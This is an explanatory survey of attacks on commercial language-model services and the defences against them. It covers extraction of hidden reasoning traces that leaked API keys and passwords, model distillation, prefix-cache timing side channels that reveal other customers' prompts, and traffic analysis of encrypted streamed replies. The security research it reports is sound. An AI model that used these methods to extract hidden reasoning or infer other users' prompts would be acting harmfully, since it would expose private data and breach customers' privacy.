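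The researchers also collected 6,708 sessions that people had published on the code and model sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face, and recovered 315,320 reasoning records from them. These records contained 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys, and 367 pieces of personal information. Most of the sensitive items from real users' sessions also appeared in the visible part of the logs. A model is unlikely to guess a long random key correctly, so these matches suggest that at least those parts of the recovered reasoning were accurate.

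Only about 0.3% of the records contained a privacy leak, but 4.9% of sessions did, because a session can include many records. A language model identified the leaks, so the totals depend partly on its judgement. Some of the personal information belonged to fictional people in test tasks. The researchers recovered 62 API keys and 33 passwords from real users' sessions alone.

The people who published these logs couldn't read the encrypted records, so they couldn't check them for secrets. Asking the model to clean up a session sometimes made the problem worse, because its hidden reasoning then listed the passwords and keys it had to remove. In real users' sessions, 64 of the sensitive items appeared nowhere in the visible conversation.

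The recovered traces also cast doubt on some summaries. For one geometry problem from a maths competition, the summary described a step-by-step solution, but in the recovered trace the model recognised the problem and stated its answer before attempting the calculation. A student model trained on an expanded version of that summary would learn a method that the original model may not have used.

### Binding a record to its context

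An encrypted record includes a *tag*, a short code that the provider computes from the record's contents with a secret key. When the record comes back, the provider computes the tag again and rejects the record if the new tag doesn't match the original. This detects changes to the record, but an exact copy passes the check wherever it comes from.

Panfilov and colleagues propose adding the account and conversation to the protected data. A record that Alice received in one conversation would then be rejected if Bob sent it, or if Alice sent it in another conversation. Providers could also reject records made by a different model, and include the preceding messages in the tag so that nobody could insert the record into an invented history.

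These checks would interfere with legitimate uses. Customers sometimes switch models partway through a conversation, and software often shortens a long history to save tokens. Either could invalidate a genuine record. Instead of sending the trace, a provider could store it on its own servers and give the customer a random identifier, but this would require more storage and a more complicated API.

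Binding also can't stop a model from revealing a trace within its original conversation, because the model has to read the trace to continue from it. The provider would still need to prevent the model from repeating the trace.

All three providers acknowledged the researchers' report, and by August 2026 the published attacks no longer worked. The providers had therefore changed something, but this doesn't show whether any of them had adopted binding. Assodigitale's *Ricercatori estraggono il ragionamento nascosto dei modelli IA* reported that Anthropic was developing short-term measures, while Google and OpenAI did not comment. Anthropic's spokesperson also stressed that the researchers had not obtained encryption keys or personal data from the company's systems. Panfilov maintained that some traces could still be extracted and that a complete fix would require redesigning the APIs.

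A second study, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), used a variant of the method to recover traces from an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. Google had already blocked it by the time of the experiments, so the three companies probably didn't close the gap at the same time.

### Scores teach less than worked solutions

Hiding scores offers even less protection against copying a skill if the model demonstrates that skill in its replies. Nie and colleagues, who measured how much of a distribution top-K access leaves ambiguous, also tested how well a student model could learn from different kinds of output. Their teacher was again the maths-trained Qwen3-0.6B, whose extra training had raised its score on maths problems from 4.0% to 44.6%. The student started from the same model without that training.

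They measured the share of the added skill that the student acquired:

(student's score − original score) / (teacher's score − original score)

A student trained on the teacher's full logits scored 26.9%, so it recovered 56% of the added skill, calculated as (26.9 − 4.0)/(44.6 − 4.0).

| What the student learned from | Score | Share of added skill |
|---|---|---|
| General text, with no teacher | 7.4% | 8% |
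| Top-K scores on maths questions | 8.8% | 12% |
| Full logits on maths questions | 26.9% | 56% |
| 2,000 worked solutions written by the teacher | 43.0% | 96% |

The 12% from top-K scores is only slightly more than a student gained from general text without a teacher, so the scores may account for little of that share.

In this test, text taught the student more than full logits did because the generated solutions showed each step of the teacher's working and how it depended on the steps before. A complete set of logits contains far more information than one chosen token, but these logits covered only the positions within the question. For the question "A box holds 12 eggs. How many eggs are in 3 boxes?", they would show what the teacher expected after "A box holds", but not how it worked through 3 × 12 = 36.

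If an API let customers request scores, append the chosen token and query again, they could obtain the teacher's whole solution one token at a time. Nie and colleagues treat this as equivalent to access to generated text. Their result therefore doesn't show that scores are useless to a copier who can collect them throughout a reply.

The training text also affects what the student learns. Training on the teacher's full logits for general text brought the student's predictions very close to the teacher's on such text, but transferred only 15% of the maths skill. A provider that measured only how closely a copy matched its model's probabilities could misjudge what the copy had learned.

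The pattern was different in a smaller programming test, where top-K scores transferred 46% of the added skill, full logits 44% and generated text 100%. The worked steps may matter less when a task depends more on knowing what the finished code should look like. Both tests used a very small teacher and a student that began as the same model, which probably makes copying easier than between unrelated models.

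### Anthropic's account of large-scale copying

In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused three Chinese AI developers of using fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's output. It claimed that they had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts:

| Company | Exchanges claimed | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
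|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

The totals average roughly 700 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a single business customer. Anthropic based its attribution on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It also claimed to have traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. But the post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution or the number of exchanges.

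Some of the alleged methods resemble the experiments above. Anthropic described requests that gave Claude a finished response and asked it to write out the reasoning behind that response. As with trace inversion, the resulting text could be useful for training even if it wasn't the model's original reasoning. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of trying to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

The post contains no response from the three companies. Assodigitale reported that Moonshot also didn't respond to a request for comment on the August study. DeepSeek had faced similar allegations in early 2025. Javaheri and colleagues say those were later rebutted, and their sources include a paper by DeepSeek's own researchers.

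Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute, and it used the post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. But in September 2026, three US government agencies, including the FBI, issued an advisory that also accused Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale distillation. The advisory supports Anthropic's accusation but doesn't confirm the company's figures.

The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much a rival's model improved. In the August study, Panfilov and colleagues found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 sometimes wrote in a style very close to Claude's. According to Assodigitale, DeepSeek's model did not show the same similarity. Neither result proves where a model's training data came from, since models trained on similar public text can also resemble each other.

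### Do anti-distillation measures survive further training?

Researchers usually test these defences by training a student model on the protected output and measuring its performance straight away. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a capable rival would then train the student further with *reinforcement learning*, in which the student attempts many problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

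This can turn a rare success into a reliable skill. If a student solves a problem on a fraction p of its attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a student model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If its chance per attempt is 0.01%, that falls to 0.6%, so reinforcement learning rarely finds a correct solution to reward. Even a rough trace can therefore be valuable if it raises the student's success rate from 0.01% to 2%.

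The researchers tested *antidistillation sampling*, which changes the teacher's choice of tokens so that its traces mislead a student. They tried three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. Students trained on the altered traces did worse at first, but after reinforcement learning, those trained at the two lower strengths performed almost as well as a student trained on unaltered traces. Only the highest strength had a lasting effect on students, and it also made the teacher nearly useless to customers.

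Summaries had a similar weakness. Javaheri and colleagues used a small, untrained open model to expand summaries into full traces, which is simpler than training an inverter. In a test with an open teacher, students trained on the expanded summaries initially did worse than those trained on the real traces, but reinforcement learning removed almost all of the difference on the harder maths tests.

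They found much the same with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, using recovered traces for comparison. For Gemini Flash 3.6, they could test expanded summaries but had no full traces to compare them with. Zhang and colleagues tested their student models without this further training, which might also shrink the advantage of a specially trained inverter.

Javaheri and colleagues conclude that any defence is likely to fail if its output contains enough information to rebuild an approximate trace. Their experiments support this for summaries and for one method of altering traces, but they covered only maths and students of at most 3 billion parameters. Much larger students might learn so much from reinforcement learning alone that a rival's traces add less, or they might make better use of the traces.

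A provider could remove more information from its answers, but customers often need the same details as someone trying to copy the model. Someone who asks for a mathematical proof needs every step, whether to check the theorem or to train a model. Javaheri and colleagues therefore see more promise in looking for patterns across many queries, although a rival can spread its queries over thousands of accounts.

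Refusing a whole subject can work if the provider is willing to lose legitimate uses. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declines cybersecurity queries, and the company reported that this had stopped a rival from using the model to improve its own cyber capabilities. A provider can't refuse mathematics or ordinary programming without giving up much of what its customers pay for.

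## What can response times reveal to another customer?

If customers share a prefix cache, one customer can sometimes tell from the speed of a reply that another recently sent a particular text.

### Why a repeated beginning is faster

Before a language model writes anything, it computes a set of intermediate numbers for each token in the prompt. These numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts begin with the same text, the server can keep the numbers for the shared beginning in a prefix cache and compute only the rest. After processing "The quick brown fox jumps", the server can reuse the numbers for the first four words when it receives "The quick brown fox runs". It can't reuse any for "A quick brown fox jumps", because the first word is different.

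A request that finds a stored beginning is a *hit*, and one that doesn't is a *miss*. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) timed both on an open model with 7 billion parameters. When the shared beginning had 2,119 tokens, the first token of the reply took 149.6 milliseconds (ms) after a miss and 32.8 ms after a hit. With 1,447 shared tokens, the times were 104.1 ms and 38.7 ms.

### Separating hits from misses

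Suppose cache misses take 150 ms on average, cache hits take 120 ms, and network delays vary randomly with a standard deviation of 60 ms. An attacker who treats anything under 135 ms as a hit will be wrong about 40% of the time. Averaging 16 measurements reduces the standard deviation to 15 ms and the error rate to 16%. With 100 measurements, the standard deviation is 6 ms and the error rate is 0.6%.

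Getting 100 independent measurements is hard because the attacker's own first query puts the text into the cache, so the next one will be a hit whether or not anyone else has sent it. To measure again, the attacker has to wait until the server discards the text and the victim sends it again. This is possible for a system prompt that a business sends with every request, but not for a question that someone asks once.

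### Guessing a prompt in pieces

A prefix cache can let an attacker confirm another customer's prompt one part at a time. Suppose a clinic's prompts contain a patient's name followed by a medical condition, and the attacker has a list of 500 names and another of 500 conditions. Guessing both at once could take 250,000 tries. But the reply is slightly faster when the name matches, even if the condition doesn't, so the attacker can find the name in at most 500 tries and then the condition in at most another 500.

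The size of the pieces depends on the server's software. Some caches match single tokens, while vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, stores blocks of 16 tokens and matches a block only if every token is correct. Addagada calculates that a block has about 10⁸³ possible values if the vocabulary has 152,000 tokens. If the attacker knows an application's template and is missing only an eight-digit account number, there are at most 100 million possibilities. Checking whether the cache contains one particular account number takes a single guess.

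Small pieces are also harder to detect. In Addagada's longer test, the cache saved 117 ms over 2,119 tokens, or about 0.055 ms per token. With the network noise in the invented example, detecting the 30 ms difference takes 100 measurements, and detecting a single token as reliably would take about 30 million.

### An audit of commercial services

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and early October 2024. To check whether customers shared a cache, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then a prompt with the same first 95% from another. They compared 250 response times for these second prompts with 250 for entirely new ones. They used new random text in every trial, so their own earlier queries couldn't affect the result.

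They detected caching at eight providers. At seven of these, one customer's prompt could speed up another's:

- Azure and OpenAI, in both cases for the embedding model text-embedding-3-small
- Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity and Replicate, for versions of Llama 3

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as the companies' documentation stated. DeepSeek's replies reported cache hits, but the researchers found no difference in timing. A provider can therefore use a cache that this kind of audit doesn't detect.

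Gu and colleagues told the providers about their findings in October 2024. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation, and OpenAI fixed the problem in its embedding model before the researchers published. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that commercial APIs now limit caches to an organisation, workspace or account. But some resellers send many users' requests through one account, and those users may still share a cache.

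The audit shows that an outsider could have checked whether someone had sent a long, known text. The researchers didn't recover any customer's prompt, and the audit doesn't show that an outsider could read unknown prompts. In preliminary tests, they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, and cache hits became indistinguishable from misses as prompts got shorter.

The timings also revealed that each token's numbers in OpenAI's embedding model depend only on earlier tokens, a design OpenAI hadn't disclosed. Otherwise, prompts with different endings couldn't have shared a cache. Giving each customer a separate cache doesn't hide this, because customers can run the same test on their own prompts.

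### Recovering prompts on laboratory servers

PromptPeek, an attack that Wu and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, uses the order of replies to recover another customer's prompt. It requires a server that gives priority to the waiting request with the longest beginning already stored. According to Sun and Xiao, the attacker surrounds a guess with dummy requests, and a correct guess moves ahead in the queue. The attacker repeats this to recover the prompt token by token.

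Addagada reports success rates of 99 to 100% for PromptPeek on SGLang, another open-source serving program, but describes a different method that picks the victim's prompt from a list of known candidates. So it is unclear what those percentages measure.

EarlyBird, an attack by Song and colleagues, tries to recover a prompt by guessing the next token and timing the reply. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) reports that it recognised 99% of cache hits and mistook only 0.3% of misses for hits. Abu Bakar also says that Song and colleagues tested the timing attack on commercial services, but Gu and colleagues describe the prompt recovery as a local simulation without network delays. The simulated attacker knew what kind of prompts to expect, cleared the cache between measurements and took more than 200 measurements per token.

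InputSnatch, by Zheng and colleagues, fills in the unknown fields of a known template. Addagada reports success rates of 62% for diseases and 13.5% for symptom descriptions. InputSnatch also works on *semantic caches*, which reuse a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. Its success rates on these caches ranged from 43% to 100% across thirteen areas of law. Gu and colleagues say that this work, too, was done mainly in simulated and controlled settings.

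In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) reran two of these attacks on their own servers. They processed one request at a time and let the cache match single tokens, both of which help the attacker. EarlyBird had to find the next token among 467 candidates, and InputSnatch had to find a name and a condition from lists of 500 each.

| Model size | EarlyBird | InputSnatch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 92.4% | 59.4% |
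| 8 billion | 33.4% | 34.2% |
| 1.8 billion | 6.2% | 0.0% |

Larger models take longer to process a prompt, so a hit saves more time and is easier to detect.

### Busy servers

Other customers' requests add noise to response times. Abu Bakar measured this by sending test prompts to a vLLM server that real people were using. The average difference between cache hits and misses was 0.78 standard deviations under ordinary traffic, but only 0.21 after Abu Bakar added two programs that kept sending requests. An attacker would need about 14 times as many measurements to make up for that. Adding more programs had no clear effect.

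Sun and Xiao found a way to get a clearer signal from a single guess. Servers process requests in steps, and each step has room for a limited number of tokens. A hit uses less of that room, so the requests queued behind it finish sooner. The attacker sends short requests before and after the guess and counts how many steps these requests take. In one test, a hit on 1,024 tokens made each of the 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 ms earlier, which gave the attacker 16 readings from one guess.

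The researchers tested this on a laboratory vLLM server while replaying traffic recorded from Microsoft's Azure service. They measured the attacker's *advantage*, which is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the probability of that answer when it isn't. For texts of at least 256 tokens, the advantage was 0.98 or higher at up to half the server's capacity. At three quarters of capacity, it ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, and the server had sometimes already discarded the victim's text.

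False alarms are a problem here too, as in membership inference. Using the upper limit of their estimated false-positive rate, Sun and Xiao calculate that a positive answer is right at least 62% of the time if one guess in a hundred is cached, and at least 14% of the time if one in a thousand is. The attack can only test texts that the attacker already has.

### Separate caches

If each customer has a separate cache, nobody can get a hit on another customer's text. In Yan and Zhang's tests, this reduced the success rate of every attack to 1% or less. But the server has to process the same text again for each customer, which raised the median time to first token by 44 to 46% on the 14-billion-parameter model.

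Giving each customer a separate cache loses more of the benefit of caching when customers' prompts begin with the same text. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep many of the benefits, because different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. Yan and Zhang tested a less favourable case, in which 64 customers of the 8-billion-parameter model sent prompts with the same sensitive beginning. The table shows the time to first token in that test, including results for two of the defences described below.

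| Defence | 8 requests per second | 16 requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 ms | 542 ms |
| Separate caches | 88 ms | 1,858 ms |
| SafeKV (selective sharing) | 88 ms | 1,777 ms |
| Mirage | 91 ms | 611 ms |

With separate caches, the repeated work made little difference at the lower load but overwhelmed the server at the higher one.

A provider can also separate customers within one physical cache by making lookups depend on the account. The server normally finds a stored block by a *hash*, a short code computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash. KVGov, a system Addagada proposed in August 2026, adds a secret value for each account to the first hash. This changes every later hash too, so two accounts can't match each other's blocks even if they send the same text.

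Computing the secret value adds about 1.3 microseconds per request, but customers lose the benefit of sharing a cache, just as they do with separate caches. Addagada tested the defence only in simulation, where the success rate of all three attacks fell from 100% to 0%. Addagada points out that both figures follow from how the simulation works.

Addagada also suggests adding the secret value only where the private part of a prompt begins, so that customers can still share a common introduction. For 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, this would keep an estimated 93% of the time saved by caching. With 1,500 shared tokens, the figure drops to 63%. Both figures are calculated from the hit and miss times above, not measured on a working system. Sun and Xiao note that an attacker could still find out which shared introduction someone had used. KVGov doesn't protect semantic caches, because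 they match by similarity and not by hash.

### Sharing only what seems harmless

SafeKV checks prompts for sensitive content and lets customers share a cache for the rest. Abu Bakar reports that it stops over 94% of attacks. On a very large model, it cut the increase in time to first token from 50% to 12%. Yan and Zhang found that it didn't slow down public prompts, but up to 2% of EarlyBird's attempts still succeeded. In the table, SafeKV is about as slow as separate caches because it classified the shared text as sensitive.

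Harmless text can still reveal something private. Sun and Xiao tested a system that looks up Wikipedia passages before answering a question. An attacker who knew when the victim was asking could identify which of four candidate passages the question had retrieved first, in 97% of cases on an idle server and 85% at half capacity. A filter could reasonably classify all of these passages as public, even though the choice of passage reveals what the question was about.

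### What Mirage proves

Yan and Zhang's own defence, Mirage, published in November 2026, keeps the cache shared and delays replies to customers who seem to be guessing. They call it "topology-aware" because it tracks how prompts branch from a common beginning. It counts the different continuations each account sends after a sensitive beginning. By default, the first continuation gets a normal reply. If another soon follows, Mirage delays the reply long enough that a cache hit would look like a slow miss, and delays all later tokens by the same amount. The GPU can serve other requests during the delay.

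With Mirage, attacks succeeded at most 0.4% of the time. A first request for a sensitive text took 150 ms, compared with 149 ms without a defence. With Mirage, it took 418 ms while an attack was under way. A customer who quickly asks two different questions that begin with the same sensitive text would also trigger the delay. When Yan and Zhang used one count for all customers, Mirage delayed 93% of legitimate requests, from 25 to 87 ms. In a simulation with separate counts, it delayed none.

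Yan and Zhang call this a "provable" defence, but the proof is conditional. It states that no test of a reply's timing can give an attacker an advantage greater than δ, provided that:

- Mirage has recognised the text as sensitive and started delaying replies
- the gaps between later tokens reveal nothing beyond what the first token's timing does
- the distributions of first-token times for hits and misses differ by at most δ

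The last condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the protection depends on how small δ is. Yan and Zhang also prove an upper limit for it:

δ ≤ (1 − q) + e + s

Here q is the share of misses that the delay is meant to cover, e is the error in Mirage's estimate of how long misses take, and s is the share of hits that arrive later than the delay target. The default for q is 0.97, so the first term is 0.03. The other two terms depend on the server, and the proof gives no values for them.

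They estimate δ at about 0.06 (2 × 0.53 − 1) from the score of a classifier built to tell hits from misses. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In their tests of the whole reply, scores were up to 0.58 on the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.63 on the 14-billion-parameter one, which would give 0.16 and 0.26 by the same calculation. All these figures are rough, because the formula is for accuracy and the scores measure ranking. A better classifier might also find a larger difference.

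Mirage leaves another gap by replying normally to a first guess. Yan and Zhang argue that one guess can't reveal a secret with many possible values, but one guess may be enough to check whether someone has asked about a particular patient or account number. An attacker with several verified accounts might get one such guess from each.

An attacker could also wait for the count to fade between guesses. In a test on the smallest model, this succeeded 76.5% of the time under assumptions that Yan and Zhang consider unrealistic, including that the victim's text stays in the cache throughout. That assumption is more realistic for some providers than for others, since Sun and Xiao found that providers' stated retention times for cached text range from about five minutes to 24 hours.

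### Can a provider hide hits and keep the speed?

Mirage's proof covers the timing of the reply to the guess, but Sun and Xiao's attack uses the timing of requests queued behind the guess. They tested an idealised defence that makes the reply to the guess look exactly like a miss, and their attack still had an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99. They didn't test Mirage, but it also lets the GPU continue at full speed, so later requests should still finish sooner after a hit, and the attack would probably work.

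Adding random delays to every reply helps only if the delays are long. To reduce the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server, Sun and Xiao needed average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the length of the hit and how they arranged the requests.

They also prove a more general limit. If ordinary customers can't detect any effect of other customers' text, that text can't speed up their replies, because a faster reply is itself a detectable effect. The provider could still save work by skipping some computation and delaying the reply, but customers wouldn't get their replies any sooner.

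Sun and Xiao therefore recommend separate caches for groups that don't trust each other. A reseller would have to tell the provider which of its users sent each request. It could do this with vLLM, which already accepts a separate cache key with each request.

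## What can an eavesdropper learn from encrypted replies?

An eavesdropper on the network can record the size and arrival time of every encrypted packet, even when customers have separate caches. Researchers have used these records to reconstruct some sentences and identify the topics of conversations.

### Why encryption leaves lengths visible

Services encrypt their replies with TLS. Its modern versions scramble the content but add only a small constant C to its length:

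encrypted size = original size + C

If encryption adds C = 22 bytes, a 122-byte encrypted message contains 100 bytes of data. Some of those bytes are formatting, and an eavesdropper can measure how many by using the same service as a customer. Encryption also doesn't change when the server sends a message.

Hiding lengths takes extra data, and hiding timing takes extra data or delays. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (Liu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) proves that some information always leaks if a system keeps the added data and delays small compared with the differences between the activities it carries. The theorem doesn't show that the leak is large enough to be useful to an eavesdropper.

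Chat services stream their replies, which can reveal the length of each token to an eavesdropper. A reply sent in one piece would reveal only its total length and arrival time. If each packet contains one token, the packet's size reveals how many characters the token has. Some services have instead sent the whole reply so far with every new token, so the increase in size from one message to the next gives the new token's length.

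### From lengths to words

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, use the sentence "I need more details about your rash." as an example. Most tokens include the space before the word, so "need" counts as five characters:

| Token | I | need | more | details | about | your | rash | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Inside a reply, a token of length 1 is almost certainly a punctuation mark, because even the word "a" has length 2 when its space is counted. The eavesdropper can therefore divide a long list of token lengths roughly into sentences.

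Many sentences fit the same lengths. In "She has a ____ and a ____", the blanks might be a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun. Weiss and colleagues count at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, which makes 796,400 possible sentences (their paper gives 795,600). If all were equally likely, the eavesdropper would have 19.6 bits of uncertainty about the two words.

Texts that fit the same sequence of lengths aren't equally likely, and a language model can learn which ones are more likely. If the previous sentence was about itching, "rash" is a much better guess for a four-letter word than "boat". Weiss and colleagues trained two versions of T5, the open model that Morris and colleagues had used to reconstruct hidden prompts. One reconstructs a reply's opening segment, roughly a sentence, from its sequence of lengths. The other reconstructs each later segment, also using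 the guess for the previous segment as context. Each model generates several guesses and keeps the one it rates as most probable.

The researchers trained these models on a large collection of GPT-4 replies and tested them on 10,000 others. They counted a reconstruction as successful if its cosine similarity to the original was above 0.5. They reconstructed 54.5% of opening segments successfully and 13.8% character for character. For whole replies, the figures were 38% and 0.27%. In the paper's abstract, the researchers claim that the attack reconstructed 29% of responses accurately and revealed the topic of 55%, but both numbers apply only to opening segments.

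The threshold is also generous. One reconstruction counted as a success even though it replaced "liver function" with "sleep patterns" in a sentence about alcohol's harmful effects. An eavesdropper can't tell the two phrases apart by length, because "liver" and "sleep" have the same number of letters, as do "function" and "patterns".

Much of the attack's accuracy comes from the stock phrases that assistants often use to begin their replies. An attacker can collect thousands of examples by paying for the service. When the researchers trained their model on general web text instead of GPT-4 replies, it succeeded on only 5% of opening segments.

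On captured traffic, the success rate for opening segments was 38% for ChatGPT's website, 53% for assistants in OpenAI's marketplace and 41% for Microsoft's Copilot. It was 18% for OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. Copilot's rate fell to 30% at busy times, when servers sometimes sent several tokens together. Weiss and colleagues examined 16 services and listed 11 as vulnerable and three as possibly vulnerable.

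### Timing under speculative decoding

Packet timing can reveal information even if every packet has the same size. One cause is *speculative decoding*, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Suppose the small model takes 5 ms per token and the large model takes 40 ms to check a batch, so drafting and checking five tokens takes 65 ms. If the large model accepts all five, they take an average of 13 ms each. If it rejects the first, the server sends one corrected token after 65 ms and starts a new draft. Predictable text therefore arrives faster than text that the small model gets wrong.

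In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) looked for this effect in GPT-4. The June 2023 version answered easy and hard requests at the same speed, but the version released in April 2024 was twice as fast on easy ones. They couldn't tell which technique OpenAI was using, but the attack doesn't require knowing it.

The researchers first tried to distinguish a request for the first 50 numbers in order from a request for 50 random numbers. With GPT-3.5, they were right 94.7% of the time after training on 500 earlier replies. With Claude 3 Opus, they were right only 60% of the time at first, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. They could tell from a packet's size how many tokens it contained, and once they corrected for this, accuracy rose to 100%.

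Recognising a topic is harder than choosing between two known messages. On open models with five different speed-up techniques, Carlini and Nasr correctly told medical from programming conversations 89.5 to 99.8% of the time after several turns. On ChatGPT's website, they used packet sizes as well as times, and from a single reply reached 79% accuracy with GPT-4 and 82% with GPT-4o, compared with 50% for guessing. They used only 40 questions, asked each one 20 times, and don't say whether the test questions were new to the classifier. They also tried to identify which of ten languages a story was written in, and were right about half the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

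These timing patterns can go out of date. Over a month, a classifier trained on the first day kept working on two Claude models but slowly got worse on GPT-4. On GPT-3.5, it worked well for most of the month, then suddenly became no better than guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

A stronger attacker might be able to add text to a victim's prompts while seeing only the timing of the replies. Carlini and Nasr showed on open models that timing could then reveal digits of a secret number in the prompt. They mention phone and credit card numbers as possible targets, but their test used numbers from 1 to 1,000.

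### Detecting one topic

An eavesdropper can look for a particular topic without reconstructing any text. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to recognise questions about whether money laundering is legal. They wrote 100 versions of the question with a language model's help and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercially available models. For comparison, they sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They varied the spacing in each question so that prefix caching wouldn't affect the timing.

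The classifiers used packet sizes, arrival times or both, and every version of the target question in the test was absent from training. McDonald and Bar Or report the *area under the precision-recall curve*. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and *recall* is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. The area is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50% in this test.

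| Model | Best score | Estimated tokens per message |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hosted by DeepSeek | 99.4% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, hosted by OpenAI | 98.6% | 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.2% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 17.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.5% | 55.3 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 71.2% | 2.2 |

According to the paper's text, 17 models scored above 98%, but its table shows only 13 at 98% or higher. For most models, packet sizes were much more informative than timing. More training data also helped in a larger test on GPT-4o.

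The target topic is very narrow. Replies to "Is money laundering illegal?" probably begin much the same way, whereas the Quora questions range from rainbows to coding courses. Including similar legal questions, such as whether tax evasion is a crime, would better test whether the classifier recognises the topic.

### When the topic is rare

In real traffic, an eavesdropper might find only one relevant conversation in 10,000. Even if the classifier wrongly flags just 0.1% of the rest, that makes about ten false alarms. If it also catches the relevant conversation, only one flag in eleven is correct, a precision of 9%. In general, with a recall of r and a false-alarm rate of f,

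precision = r / (r + 9,999 × f)

A classifier with a recall of 20% and the same false-alarm rate has a precision of 2%. To raise precision to 50%, the eavesdropper would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about one in 50,000.

McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to this ratio and report 100% precision at 20% recall for 17 of the 28 models. They warn that these figures are extrapolations, and the small amount of test data makes them very uncertain. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the projected precision falls from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall. By the formula above, 10.5% corresponds to one false alarm in about 2,350 unrelated conversations. That is close to a fifth of the 11,716 Quora questions, so it is probable that the test set contained about 2,350 of them and that a single false alarm caused the whole drop.

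A classifier that makes no mistakes on 2,350 conversations could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.13%, at 95% confidence. At that rate and 20% recall, its precision would be about 1.5%, not 100%. Even if it made no mistakes on all 11,716 questions, its precision could still be as low as about 7%.

An eavesdropper who watches the same people for longer can reduce false alarms by requiring more than one alarm before flagging someone. Suppose each person has 100 unrelated conversations and the false-alarm rate is 0.1% per conversation. If the errors are independent, 9.5% of people would have at least one false alarm, but only 0.5% would have two or more. In practice, the errors might not be independent, because someone who often asks about banking law might trigger the same mistake repeatedly.

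### Accuracy outside the training conditions

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, built a public benchmark of 60,000 exchanges with ten open models, partly to test how well such attacks work when conditions change. The researchers ran all the models themselves rather than using the cloud services mentioned in the paper's full title, so the results don't show whether commercial providers' defences work.

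The 60,000 exchanges come from only 60 prompts, which the researchers sent to each model 100 times. The prompts fall into six categories, including summarising, programming and mathematics. According to the abstract, the classifiers recognised the category with an average accuracy of 76.7%. In the main analysis, which tested each classifier on prompts it hadn't seen, accuracy was 67.4% using the reply's packets alone, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The classifiers often confused programming with mathematics, perhaps because both produce long answers with several steps.

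Identifying which of the ten models had produced a reply was easier, at 95.7% on unseen prompts. The most useful features were the sizes of *bursts*, runs of consecutive packets in the same direction. Pouryousef and colleagues estimate that these carry 3.02 bits of information about the model's identity, out of a possible log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32.

They also recorded groups of AI agents working together on ten kinds of task, such as fixing software or analysing contracts. The agents communicated either directly or through a central planner. The table shows how accuracy changed when the traffic no longer matched the training conditions. Random guessing would be 10% accurate in each row.

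| What the classifier identifies | What changed | Same conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Wording of the prompts | 93.2% | 69.5% |
| Model | Temperature | 93.2% | 75.0–88.8% |
| Agents' task | How the agents communicate | 83.0% | 52.0% |

The classifiers also had to choose from a fixed list that always included the right answer, but a real eavesdropper would see models and activities that aren't on the list. Lengthening the list from five models to twenty reduced accuracy from 98.5% to 92.2%, a smaller drop than changing the conditions caused.

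### What the defences leave visible

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, using their money-laundering classifier. Carlini and Nasr proposed constant-rate delivery, the last defence in the table.

| Defence | What stays visible | Cost | Score without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Timing, number of messages, approximate total length | Extra bandwidth | 97.5%, 92.9% |
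| Groups of five tokens | Length and timing of each group | Short delays | 98.2%, 94.8% |
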